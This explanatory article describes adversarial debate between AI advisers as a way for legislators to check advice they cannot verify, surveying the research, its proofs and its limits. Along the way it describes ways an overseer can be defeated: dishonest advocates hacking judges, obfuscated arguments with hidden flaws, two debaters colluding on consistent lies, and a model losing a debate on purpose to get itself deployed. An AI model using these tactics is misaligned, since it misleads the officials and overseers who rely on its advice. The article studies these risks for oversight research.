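# Adversarial debate between rival AI advisers before legislators and officials

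## What the proposal is and the ideas behind it

Adversarial debate between AI advisers is a way to use advice that the recipient cannot check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and each tries to show the other's mistakes. Someone who knows less about the subject than either system then decides which has the better case. AI safety researchers proposed the method in 2018, mainly as a way to train AI systems. The idea of holding such debates before legislators and officials came later, and there appears to be no published trial in which a government measured how well it works.

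Suppose a legislative committee must vote on a bill to pay for a levee, an earth embankment built along a river to prevent flooding. According to a 300-page analysis written by an AI system, the levee will cost $400 million and is worth building. No committee member or aide can check this, because the parts that matter depend on hydrology and engineering that none of them has studied. Real officials already take advice from AI systems. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, lists officials who use chatbots for research that informs ministerial decisions and lawmakers who use them when drafting legislation.

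### Why a second opinion does not settle the matter

For a second opinion, the committee puts the same question to an AI system from another company, which estimates the cost at $600 million and advises against building. It helps the members to know that at least one of the analyses is wrong, but they have no way to tell which. Agreement between the two systems would have been weaker evidence than the members might suppose, since both could have made the same mistake.

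Philosophers know this as the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how laypeople should decide which of two rival experts is more credible. They can try to work out the issue themselves or judge which expert is more reliable. The later *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that most philosophers have preferred the second approach because experts' training gives them such an advantage that a novice has little hope of settling the issue directly. The committee could judge two human engineers by their licences, past projects and who pays them, but it has less to go on with two AI systems, and a system's good record on other tasks may be little evidence that it is right about this river.

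Debate is meant to reopen the direct route. By arguing, the two systems pick out one much smaller dispute, and the members have to settle only that rather than work out what the levee will cost.

Debate belongs to *scalable oversight*, the study of methods by which people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The problem can arise even if the system is better only at the skills that matter. The committee's members may understand politics far better than their AI adviser does and still be unable to check its soil calculations. An *advocate* is an AI system or a person assigned to argue one side. The *judge* is whoever decides after hearing the advocates.

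Experimenters also need something to compare debate with, and they usually choose *consultancy*, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. A single adviser argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. The experimenters pick that answer at random from a right one and a wrong one, so the adviser is wrong about half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case, in which the adviser has access to the truth but may not report it. Many real advisers are right more often than that, so even if judges do better with debate than with consultancy, they may not do better than with an ordinary AI system that is trying to be helpful.

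### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the observation that tasks differ in how hard they are to supervise. A person can do some tasks herself. There are others, such as a backflip, that she can't do but can recognise when done well. Harder still are tasks where an answer can look good but have a hidden flaw that she needs help to see. The criticism that points out the flaw may also be flawed, which calls for a reply, and so on. In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving recalled worrying that this would lead to an endless pile of explanations of explanations. After the success of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, he saw that if each layer's task is to find flaws in the layer below, the pile becomes a two-player game, of a kind computers had become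 very good at.

In a debate, both agents see the question and state their answers, then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins while the other loses. In the original version, the agents choose what to argue and may give the same answer. Later experiments usually assign the sides, so one agent has to defend a wrong answer.

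Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two agents, Alice and Bob, who debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, and the judge leans his way because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The debate should therefore end when one agent has no more arguments it expects to change the judge's mind, which may be some time after the judge first feels sure.

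The agents in this exchange leave much unsaid, including the merits of Bali's beaches and the Alaskan summer. They follow one line of argument out of an enormous number of possible ones, and the proposal depends on that line being informative about the rest. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching a game of Go. A beginner cannot tell whether a professional's opening move was good, but she can count the score at the end. If both players were strong, the result is evidence about the moves, because each player had every reason to attack where the other was weakest.

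Debate makes a long report manageable in the same way. In the interview, Irving imagined two agents that each write a book, one of which has a bad argument buried in its 300 pages. The other agent wins by pointing to that passage. In the committee's case, the advocate against the levee might say that the $400 million estimate assumes clay from a quarry five miles away, that the quarry has closed, and that hauling clay from the next one would add $200 million. The advocate for the levee replies that the quarry has reopened. An aide can call the quarry to check. If both advocates argued well, the answer settles the point on which the two estimates differ, and the members don't have to learn hydrology. They do need access to the real page and the real quarry, because, as Irving and colleagues remark, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if the coin stays hidden.

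The three authors' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a story consistent with whatever the opponent may bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the example of a cat photograph that the judge cannot see. A debater who claims the cat is a dog explains its green eye as a blade of grass, and then has to explain why there is no green just above or below it. When OpenAI staff played this game informally, the honest player tended to win. To be fair to the liar, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information.

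Irving and colleagues treated the claim as a hypothesis, and the one experiment they measured was very simple. The judge was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two AI agents took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, accuracy rose to 88.9%. That figure depended on making the dishonest agent name its digit in advance. When it could change its claim during the debate, the honest agent won only about 74% of the time. These conditions are far from those of a committee hearing, where an advocate can do much worse than present evidence selectively. The benefit of fixing each side's position at the start may carry over better, since a vague or shifting claim is hard to refute in any setting.

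### What has to be true for debate to work

Debate was proposed chiefly as a way to train AI systems. The hope was that a system rewarded for winning debates would learn to give honest answers, and could then answer without an opponent. *UK AISI Alignment Team* (Hilton, 2025) introduces research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, into this use of debate. The committee would instead hold a debate, probably between commercial systems, to get advice on one bill.

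For that purpose, the hope about lies depends on three claims all being true: the advocates can find each other's errors, they have reason to expose the errors they find, and the judge can recognise a good objection. Suppose the quarry has closed. The opposing advocate may miss this, or it may have the information but not raise it. Or it may raise the point clearly, and the members may dismiss it because the chair has wanted a levee for years. In each case the committee votes on the wrong figure after the debate, perhaps with more confidence than before.

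Whether advocates can find errors depends on how strong they are and how well hidden the errors are. Irving's example is a debate about whether black swans exist. An advocate who denies it loses to an opponent who produces one, but if only one exists, the opponent has to find it. Irving and colleagues also wanted the advocates evenly matched, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the weaker could not refute. They proposed using two copies of the same system, but copies are likely to overlook the same things, which is a drawback for the committee. Relevant evidence includes mathematical work on which debate rules would guarantee that the honest side can win, research on long arguments whose flaws nobody can locate, and comparisons of models from different vendors, which show how often rival systems make the same mistakes.

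An advocate that finds an error also needs a reason to mention it. In the 2018 design, the scoring provides that reason, because an agent gains only what its opponent loses. The designers considered rewarding both agents for honesty but decided against it because, without an independent test of honesty, the two could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward. BlueDot Impact's introductory explainer, *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?*, gives the example of two models debating whether a laboratory should deploy them, where the one arguing against might lose on purpose. The committee faces a more ordinary problem. A commercial chatbot told to oppose the levee receives no score for winning, and how hard it argues depends on training that its vendor did for other purposes. Economists have modelled when competing advocates reveal what they know,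 and AI researchers have trained models to debate. There is also a long record of human devil's advocates, who are assigned to argue against a plan.

The judge's part is the least certain, as the 2018 paper acknowledged. It raised the problem of belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. A judge may also fail without any bias. Irving described an informal debate about quantum computing in which he argued the true side. Early on, the judge misunderstood how he had framed the question. Nobody noticed, and his case looked harder than it was until the end. He concluded that judges should probably speak during the debate, but this also shows a dishonest advocate what the judge is likely to fall for. Researchers call the exploitation of such weaknesses *judge hacking*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*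 (2026) traces this danger to people's reliance on prior beliefs and intuitions. An advocate may not even need to lie, since the framing of true evidence can shape how a judge interprets it, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns. Experiments with human judges test this part of the proposal most directly. Courts and citizens' assemblies, which are panels of randomly selected citizens who hear evidence and make recommendations, provide a longer but less controlled record of laypeople weighing what experts tell them.

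### Questions of fact and questions of value

Researchers have studied debate mostly on questions of fact, because they need to know the right answer to score a judge. What a levee will cost is a question of this kind, since the final bills will reveal the answer. There is no such answer to whether the owners of riverside property or all taxpayers should pay for it. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about short stories, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had judges rate factual claims as true or false. OpenAI's announcement left value-laden questions for later tests.

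Irving suggested two ways to test debate without an answer key. One uses pairs of job applications that differ only in whether the applicant's name sounds black or white. The verdict should be the same for both, however good the applicant is, so if an advocate can win by using the name to sway the judge, debate has failed. In the other, a coin toss decides which of two experts who agree on a question must argue the opposite view. Both methods are clever, but they work only where people already agree on at least part of the answer, and legislators spend much of their time on questions where people don't.

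The hope that lies are hard to defend helps little with the question of who should pay, because neither advocate need be lying. An advocate can still expose a false premise, or a principle that its opponent applies to homeowners but not to farmers. Even then, reasonable members may still disagree. *OmouAI* (2026), which presents an AI system for policy deliberation, points out that the parties to policy disputes hold different values and weigh the same evidence differently. Members can be mistaken about the cost, and an advocate that moves them towards the right figure helps them. But voters chose them to decide who should pay, and it is much less clear that a persuasive AI system should influence that decision at all.

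A committee cannot separate questions of fact from questions of value just by sending the factual ones to the advocates. Irving and Askell (2019) observe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that values are entangled with a large number of facts about the world. In a policy analysis, factual estimates also depend on value choices, which appear in a 300-page report as numbers in a table. The cost of a levee, for example, depends on its height, which depends on whether the town should be safe from a once-in-a-hundred-years flood or a once-in-five-hundred-years flood. Whether the levee is worth building depends on how much weight to give damage forty years from now.

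In *Machine Advisors*, a philosophical case for giving democratic assemblies AI advisers, Špecián (2024) rejects an "accuracy only" view of advice, partly because an adviser has to select and frame its material, and the values of the company that built it can influence those choices. He suggests debates between AI systems as a remedy for advice that is correct but selective, though he doubts that they go far enough. He would add dissenting opinions that explain the assumptions, uncertainties and value trade-offs behind a recommendation. In the levee debate, an advocate might point out that the $400 million buys protection only against the hundred-year flood. Its opponent would have made no error that the judge could punish, but the members would now know that they have a level of safety to choose, which they can do without being engineers.

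## Mathematical results on debate before a weaker judge

In the levee example, a dispute over a 300-page analysis came down to one phone call to a quarry. Computer scientists have proved that debate can reduce a very large class of questions to one small point in this way, if the advocates argue perfectly and the judge decides that point correctly. Their proofs belong to complexity theory, which sorts questions by how much time or memory a computer needs to answer them. The judge in the proofs represents a person but is a simple program, and the advocates are far more powerful computers.

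A weaker judge can decide a question by debate if the advocate with the right answer can win whatever the opponent does. The judge only applies the rules and checks whatever is left at the end, without working out the answer itself.

### From one adviser to two

Irving and colleagues gave a mathematical version of their ranking of tasks by how hard they are to supervise. On her own, the judge can check whether a column of figures adds up. With an adviser she does not trust, she can also split a 50-digit number into two factors, because the adviser can name them and she can multiply them to check. But a single adviser is little help if she wants the shortest round trip through fifty towns, because she cannot tell whether the route it offers is the shortest. If there is also an opponent, it can try to produce a shorter route, and if a perfect opponent cannot do so, she knows that none exists.

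Each further round of replies lets debate settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube, perfect play gives the right answer to every question in a class called PSPACE. The class contains every question that a computer could answer with an amount of memory that grows in the same way, however long it had to run.

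One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice, again debating Bob, states how many primes there are below a trillion and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. The judge gets the figure for the upper half by subtraction. If Alice's total is wrong, the figure for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After about forty halvings, a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some subtraction and one primality test instead of a trillion. If Alice's total was right, she can answer truthfully at every step, and Bob never finds a half that is wrong.

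A cost estimate has a similar form. The levee's total is a sum over stretches of the river, and each stretch's cost is a sum of materials and labour, so an opponent who thinks the total is $200 million too low can trace the difference to a specific item, such as the cost of clay for one stretch. Irving and colleagues note that this works perfectly when considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but may not otherwise. Deciding whether the levee is worth building requires weighing safety against money and farmland, and there is no agreed rule for combining those. They also describe the complexity results as only analogies, since they do not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

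### One step in a million

Officials have little time to read even a short debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied the minimum number of bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, that a judge must read from the transcript to always reach the right verdict. They call this number the debate query complexity.

The main tool in these results is cross-examination, in which one debater challenges a single step of the other's work rather than questioning a witness. Suppose Alice does a calculation in small operations that each turn two bits into one, and writes down every result. Bob either accepts her work or points to one operation whose result he says does not follow from its inputs. The judge checks that operation by applying its rule to the two inputs and comparing the result with Alice's. For example, if the result should be 1 only when both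 inputs are 1, and Alice has written 1 where an input is 0, Bob wins. He also wins if he points to her final line and it contradicts the answer she was defending. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her operations does not follow from its inputs, because otherwise the last line would be the right answer. Bob can name that operation, and it will fail the check. If Alice has made no mistake, any operation Bob names will pass.

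The judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where the size is the number of operations. For a calculation of 2²⁰ operations, about a million, Bob needs 20 bits to identify one of them, because each bit halves the remaining possibilities. The judge also reads one bit for Alice's claimed result and two for the inputs, for a total of 23. A calculation twice as long needs 24 bits, and one with a billion operations needs 33.

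Some questions in PSPACE need calculations too long for anyone to write out. For these, the advocates first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then works through the transcript in the judge's place to find the winner, writing out every step of the judge's reasoning, and Bob names a step that is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the judge then reads only O(log n) bits, which is at most some fixed multiple of log n, where n is the length of the question. They also proved the converse, that every question a judge can settle with so little reading belongs to the same class (strictly PSPACE/poly, in which the judge may also have one set of notes for all questions of a given length).

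For a question a million bits long, these results imply that the judge needs to read about 20 bits. That is the minimum if every bit of the question can affect the answer, though a constant factor can make the true figure larger. If checking the transcript took a trillion operations, the bound would be only 43 bits.

These numbers are not estimates of a committee's workload. In the first example, 20 of the 23 bits are only a page reference. The measure counts what the judge reads but leaves out the time she needs to understand it, which is a second for one operation on two bits and might be a week for one step in a soil analysis. It also leaves out the work of the advocates, who have unlimited computing power in these proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when that power is limited, how to count questions about human values, and whether debates between real language models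 behave as the theory predicts.

### When the honest side has limited computing power

In theory, an honest advocate with unlimited computing power wins the debate even if the winning reply would take a billion years to find and the lie took only a second to write. A real AI system could not find that reply in time, so the honest advocate would lose.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which, if answering the question honestly takes T steps, the honest side needs only about T log T steps to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The calculation may include questions for a person, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair, but the number the judge has to put to a real person stays the same however long the calculation gets. Their motivating example is a long contract in which a misplaced comma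 could cost millions. A person would check only a few sentences of it, depending on what the advocates dispute.

Their other example is closer to policy advice. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and asks Alice to review the published studies, leaving out any with clear flaws. Alice drops one study and estimates that 75% of people would agree it is flawed. Bob objects. The judge asks human raters only whether that study is flawed, so nobody has to read the others. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

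When human answers vary like this, the proof needs the conclusion to be stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability by a number K. If the probability of a "yes" on each human judgment changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may change by at most K points. The number of human answers required grows with the square of K, and is "constant" only in that it does not depend on the length of the calculation. When K is 1, the published protocol requires many millions of answers about the one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were presumably trying to keep the proof simple rather than the number small. A few hundred raters are usually enough to distinguish 75% agreement from 65%, but that is still far more than the perhaps twenty members of a committee.

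The proof also requires an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. This requirement excludes obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither the judge nor the opposing advocate can feasibly find.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Under cross-examination, the outcome of the whole debate depends on one small judgment. If the judge gets it wrong, the wrong side wins, so judge hacking only requires steering the dispute to a point she is likely to misjudge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, assumes that human answers reward the truth reliably enough.

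In a 2025 post for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Irving proposed a way to weaken this assumption. Suppose the judge is wrong on at most 1% of questions, but nobody knows which. Alice tries to establish a claim, and Bob may replace the judge's answers to up to 1% of the questions, choosing both the questions and the new answers. If both play perfectly, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds up against every such replacement. A case for the levee that rests on the judge's reading of one letter from the quarry would fail, since Bob could replace that reading. Alice might also need delivery records and quotes from other suppliers. The rule deliberately makes it hard for Alice to win, and when she loses, the committee learns only that she could not establish the claim safely.

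It is hard to say what the 1% is a share of. A judge may be right on 99% of the questions that people normally ask her, while skilled advocates lead her to strange questions, most of which fall in the remaining 1%. Irving raises this problem himself. A reader comments under the post that the questions bearing on any one topic are a tiny share of all questions, so Bob might be able to replace every answer that matters. His allowance might cover everything anyone could ask about this river. It is also unclear how to measure the judge's error rate on questions where nobody has the right answers. One commenter suggests letting larger teams of experts spend longer on a sample of the questions, which would give at least a rough estimate.

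### Checking one system without an opponent

If finding two evenly matched advisers is hard, a committee might prefer to question one. Complexity theorists have known since the 1990s that a weak judge can check a single powerful adviser's claims about calculations that have an exact mathematical definition. Those methods do not work when the calculation includes questions to a person, because the judge can ask the questions but cannot express the person's answers as a formula. Debate can handle these calculations by adding an opposing adviser.

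Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Their method needs only one system, but it requires that the conclusion stay the same if a small share of the human judgments behind it change. In one version, the AI system lists every judgment call in its analysis, along with the answer it thinks a person would give. It sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the list, so that it cannot alter the list later, and proves by a standard cryptographic method that its conclusion follows from the list. If the conclusion would hold even if 1% of the entries were wrong, the judge checks 200 entries at random, however long the list is. When more than 1% are wrong, these checks miss all the errors at most about 13% of the time, and repeating them lowers that risk.

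No method of this kind can work for every analysis. If the conclusion depends on every judgment being right, the judge has to check them all. Suppose the levee analysis contains 10,000 entries and only the one about the quarry is wrong. That entry changes the cost by half, but 200 random checks have only a 2% chance of finding it. An opponent who knows that the quarry has closed can challenge that entry directly.

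*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows the human checker to make mistakes, whereas Chen and colleagues treat human answers as correct by definition. Each passed check adds to the evidence, one failed check ends the review, and the checker accepts the claim once the evidence crosses a threshold set in advance. This limits the chance that she accepts a false claim, whatever the AI system does, but may take many checks. The paper's example is a conference schedule that has to satisfy 100 requirements. If one requirement fails, a random check has a 1% chance of landing on it. An organiser who carries out 90% of checks correctly and wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a bad schedule needs 332 passed checks, so going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker. With so many checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule also falls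 to almost zero, because any mistake may lead the organiser to reject it.

A few checks are enough only if each is likely to expose an error. Zhang and colleagues give a test for the product of two large tables of numbers that catches a wrong result at least half the time, and five rounds are enough to meet their targets. Policy advice rarely comes with such a test. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations, without human participants, in which a smaller AI model questioned a larger one about its answers to graduate-level science questions. The smaller model accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones without any revision. On a much harder exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. These reviews did not follow the formal checking rules, so they do not test the theorem, but they suggest that questioning one adviser is of little use to someone who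 cannot follow the answers.

### How well a policy analysis fits

All of these results require the reasoning to be written out. A cost spreadsheet nearly meets this requirement, since each cell has a formula and inputs. The prose of a policy report does not, because a sentence such as "the town will grow moderately" can stand for dozens of unstated steps. Cross-examination also finds steps that are wrong, but a report can mislead by leaving something out. An analysis that never considers buying out the forty houses most at risk can mislead even if every line in it is correct. The committee can partly address this through its choice of the claim to be debated. If an advocate must defend the levee as the best option under $500 million, and not just the arithmetic, it loses when its opponent names a better option. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly let the AI system propose its own method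 but require it to justify the method step by step, and the opponent can attack that justification too.

The judge must also be able to check one step without understanding the rest of the argument. Irving and colleagues imagined a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in which the dispute shrinks to one inference that a layperson can follow without knowing what the terms mean. They were unsure whether people could do this. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 by Saunders and colleagues, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Steps in a policy analysis may be even harder to separate because, for example, whether one soil sample is typical of the riverbank depends on the other samples.

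Small changes in a policy analysis can also have large effects. An analyst who discounts future damage at 3% a year counts a dollar of flood damage forty years from now as 31 cents today. At 4% it is 21 cents, a third less, so a levee that was only just worth building at 3% is not worth building at 4%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability for varying human answers, and Chen and colleagues require it for random checks. That stability is therefore least likely to hold in close cases, where a committee most needs help.

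The proofs assume that both advocates and the judge can consult the same source for any fact or judgment, and that its answer is final. A committee can come close to this for river-gauge records or a quarry's opening hours. It cannot if each advocate brings its own flood model, because the dispute may then end with two different numbers and no way for members to look up which is right. No source has a final answer to questions of value, such as how much safety the town should have.

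Finally, Bob has to find the mistake. In a pure calculation he can redo the work and compare results, which takes him about as much computation as it took Alice. But if he starts from the same outdated list of suppliers, he will not discover that the quarry has closed. He will then point to some harmless step or accept the analysis, and the judge will check what she is shown and find nothing wrong, leaving a transcript that looks just like one in which Alice was right.

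## Long policy analyses with a flaw nobody can locate

An opposing advocate may know that an analysis is wrong but be unable to say where. Suppose the AI system arguing against the levee has the final bills for a dozen similar levees, all of which cost far more than the estimated $400 million. It can be fairly confident that the estimate is too low. But the estimate rests on a hundred figures for soil, pumps and labour, each of which looks reasonable, and the system cannot work out from the other levees' bills which figure is wrong. It can tell the committee only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

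The levee analysis is then an *obfuscated argument*, which the proof for advocates with limited computing power has to exclude. Even the advocate who wrote it may not know where the flaw is. Clearer writing would not help, since every sentence may already be easy to follow.

### How researchers found the problem

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI studied how non-experts could get correct answers from experts, and tried out debate with people in every role (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports how this work continued and where it got stuck.

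The advocates argued for right or wrong answers to physics problems about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. The team hired its first judges online, and they did poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The team then kept only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument but probably could not solve the problem themselves.

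Dishonest advocates found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them. Some gave evasive answers, so each advocate had to state definite claims, and the debate then took up one disputed claim at a time. Others changed the meaning of a word partway through. To catch this, the team asked a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement what that statement meant.

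None of these changes prevented obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest advocate could construct one for every physics question they were studying. They gave no figures for how often the tactic worked, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Their report is good evidence that skilled people can build such arguments, but it doesn't show how often an advocate would succeed with one before a committee.

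Irving described the discovery more loosely in an early-2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. He recalled that human advocates won by trying to "veer the debate into an area where everything is confusing", and said that nobody had predicted this from theory. Barnes and Christiano give him more credit. They say that he and others had raised the general problem years before, and that the new finding was how easily people could create it in ordinary language. Confusion is a broader problem than obfuscation, because a judge can get lost even when the honest advocate knows where the mistake is.

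Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building these arguments. Suppose both advocates know that a proposed levee will cost more than $400 million. The advocate for the levee claims that the layer of clay under the riverbank is unbroken, and that with an unbroken layer the levee will cost $400 million. Nobody has drilled there, so the layer is as likely to be broken as not. The first claim is false if the layer is broken, and the second is false if it isn't. The opponent therefore knows that at least one of the claims is false but cannot say which.

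The advocate then supports each claim with two more of the same kind. In a version of the recipe that uses formal logic, no matter how many times the advocate repeats this step, exactly one claim at the bottom level is false. After ten rounds, that level has 1,024 claims, and any claim the judge examines there has a 99.9% chance of being true.

### One bad estimate in a hundred

A cost-benefit study of the levee might combine 100 smaller estimates and find benefits of $450 million against costs of $400 million. The one bad estimate allows $3 million for strengthening the ground under the bank, which will cost $203 million. The committee's aides have time to check five estimates. If they choose at random, they have a 5% chance of finding the bad one, and they would need to check fifty to have an even chance. Starting with the largest figures would not help, because a badly underestimated cost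 looks small.

The advocate for the levee points out that the five estimates the aides checked were all correct. Its opponent replies that one of the other 95 must be wrong. The opponent is right in this case, but it could say much the same about a study with no mistakes.

Suppose every estimate deserves 99% confidence, which is a high standard for a forecast of construction costs, and that errors are independent of each other. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. Even someone who believes in the study must then admit that it probably contains an error. For 90% confidence that there is none, each estimate would have to deserve about 99.9%. (This counts any error as fatal, which is fair for a chain of reasoning but too harsh for a sum of costs, where small errors partly cancel.)

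Barnes and Christiano had the same difficulty with honest arguments about physics. They wrote out less than half of one argument, and it already contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest advocate on a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

### Why the judge cannot tell the two cases apart

Whether the study is sound or has one bad estimate, the judge sees a long argument, one advocate who says an error is unlikely, and another who says there is bound to be one. Checking a few estimates is unlikely to show her which kind of study she has, because almost all the estimates are right even in the flawed one.

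Random checks give her little evidence that the study is sound. A sound study always passes five of them, and a study with one bad estimate passes 95% of the time. If she starts out thinking the two are equally likely, five clean checks should raise her confidence that the study is sound from 50% to 51%. Fifty clean checks should raise it to 67%.

If the opposing adviser fails to name an error in a study, a legislator should trust the study more, but how much more depends on how good the opponent is at finding errors. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that the study is sound. If the opponent would find a real error four times out of five, its failure should raise her confidence to 83%. If it would find one only one time in twenty, her confidence should rise only to 51%. An honest advocate with a sound study would therefore benefit from convincing her that the opponent would have found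 any flaw. Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments as a problem when the honest advocate cannot do this.

A reader of the post suggested holding a second debate about whether the argument is the suspicious kind. The reply was that an expert may find it hard to defend her suspicion in a debate. After solving hundreds of physics problems, she may feel that an approach will get messy, and although that feeling reflects real knowledge, a layperson can't check it.

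A committee could instead test how well the opposing system finds errors. Its staff could take an old study whose outcome they know, plant ten errors in it and count how many the system finds. If it finds eight, its failure to find a flaw in the levee study is some evidence that the study is sound. The test would probably overstate the system's ability, since staff can plant only errors they know how to make, and a flaw that depends on ground nobody has drilled may be much harder to find.

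### A debate in which one side gives probabilities

The standard mathematical example of an obfuscated argument concerns prime numbers. Computers can quickly show that a large number is not prime without finding its divisors. Finding them, which is called factoring, can be far harder. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is really the product of two huge primes. She splits the range of possible divisors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Bob runs the quick test and knows that she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to say which interval contains a divisor. If he guesses, Alice splits that interval again, and the debate will probably end at a number that doesn't divide hers. When Alice and Bob counted primes in the earlier example, he could always say which half was wrong because the proof gave him unlimited computing power.

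The example works for any number that neither advocate can factor, so the size needed depends on the state of the art. Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that a researcher using Claude factored a 270-digit number in September 2026, but the 617-digit RSA-2048 remained out of reach of conventional computers. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts in December saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

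In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) make Bob's job easier. He estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

Alice states an answer, and Bob gives the probability that it is right. She receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average if Bob thinks her answer is likely to be right. She then splits her claim into a few smaller ones that together would settle it, and Bob gives probabilities for those, including how likely they are to be true or false together. His new probabilities must be consistent with his first, so he cannot say that her original claim is probably wrong while treating every part as certain.

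Before Alice sees the new numbers, she bets on whether Bob's old one was too high or too low. Bob loses whatever she gains on each bet. If the new numbers imply a different probability for the claim, she gains in proportion to the difference if she bet correctly and loses the same amount if she didn't. She then chooses one of the smaller claims, preferably the one where she thinks Bob is furthest from the truth, and they repeat the process with higher stakes. The last claim is small enough for a person to judge, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that person's answer, depending on whether she predicted the direction correctly.

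The levee study shows why hiding a flaw no longer gives an advantage. Bob says that the total is wrong, that exactly one of the 100 estimates is bad, and that each has a 1% chance of being the bad one. Alice doesn't know which it is either, so she picks an estimate and bets that Bob has been too pessimistic about it. In 99 cases out of 100, the judge finds the estimate correct and Alice gains 0.01. In the other case she loses 0.99, so her average gain is zero. If Bob had been required to name the bad estimate, he could only have guessed, and Alice would have won 99 times out of 100.

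### When a correct argument loses

Now suppose that Alice's study is right and Bob makes the same speech anyway. Each estimate the judge checks is correct, so Alice gains 0.01 every time, which hardly makes up for Bob's flat denial of a true conclusion. Bob can deny it with only a small penalty because the conclusion depends on all 100 estimates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable, and they measure stability by a number, ρ (rho). If each part of a correct argument has at most a small chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong must be at most ρ times as high, however the errors are related. For a chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step can then add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong, if the errors never occur together. Independent errors sometimes occur together, which is why the earlier calculation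 left a 37% chance that the study was sound.

The paper's example of a stable argument is a review of drug studies, two-thirds of which find that the drug works. The majority could change only if a quarter of those favourable studies were wrong, so ρ is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about what the majority shows. To deny the conclusion outright, Bob has to give at least one sound study a 25% chance of being wrong, and Alice can pick that study and win a substantial amount.

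An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, but Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable. The method is therefore cautious and rejects correct but unstable arguments, because it cannot tell them from false ones. Alice needs only one stable argument for her answer, but she may not know how to produce one.

### What remains unproved or untested

The theorem concerns average scores over many questions, which a developer could use to train an AI system. The committee is deciding on only one levee, and the theorem does not show that a judge can tell who is right in a particular debate.

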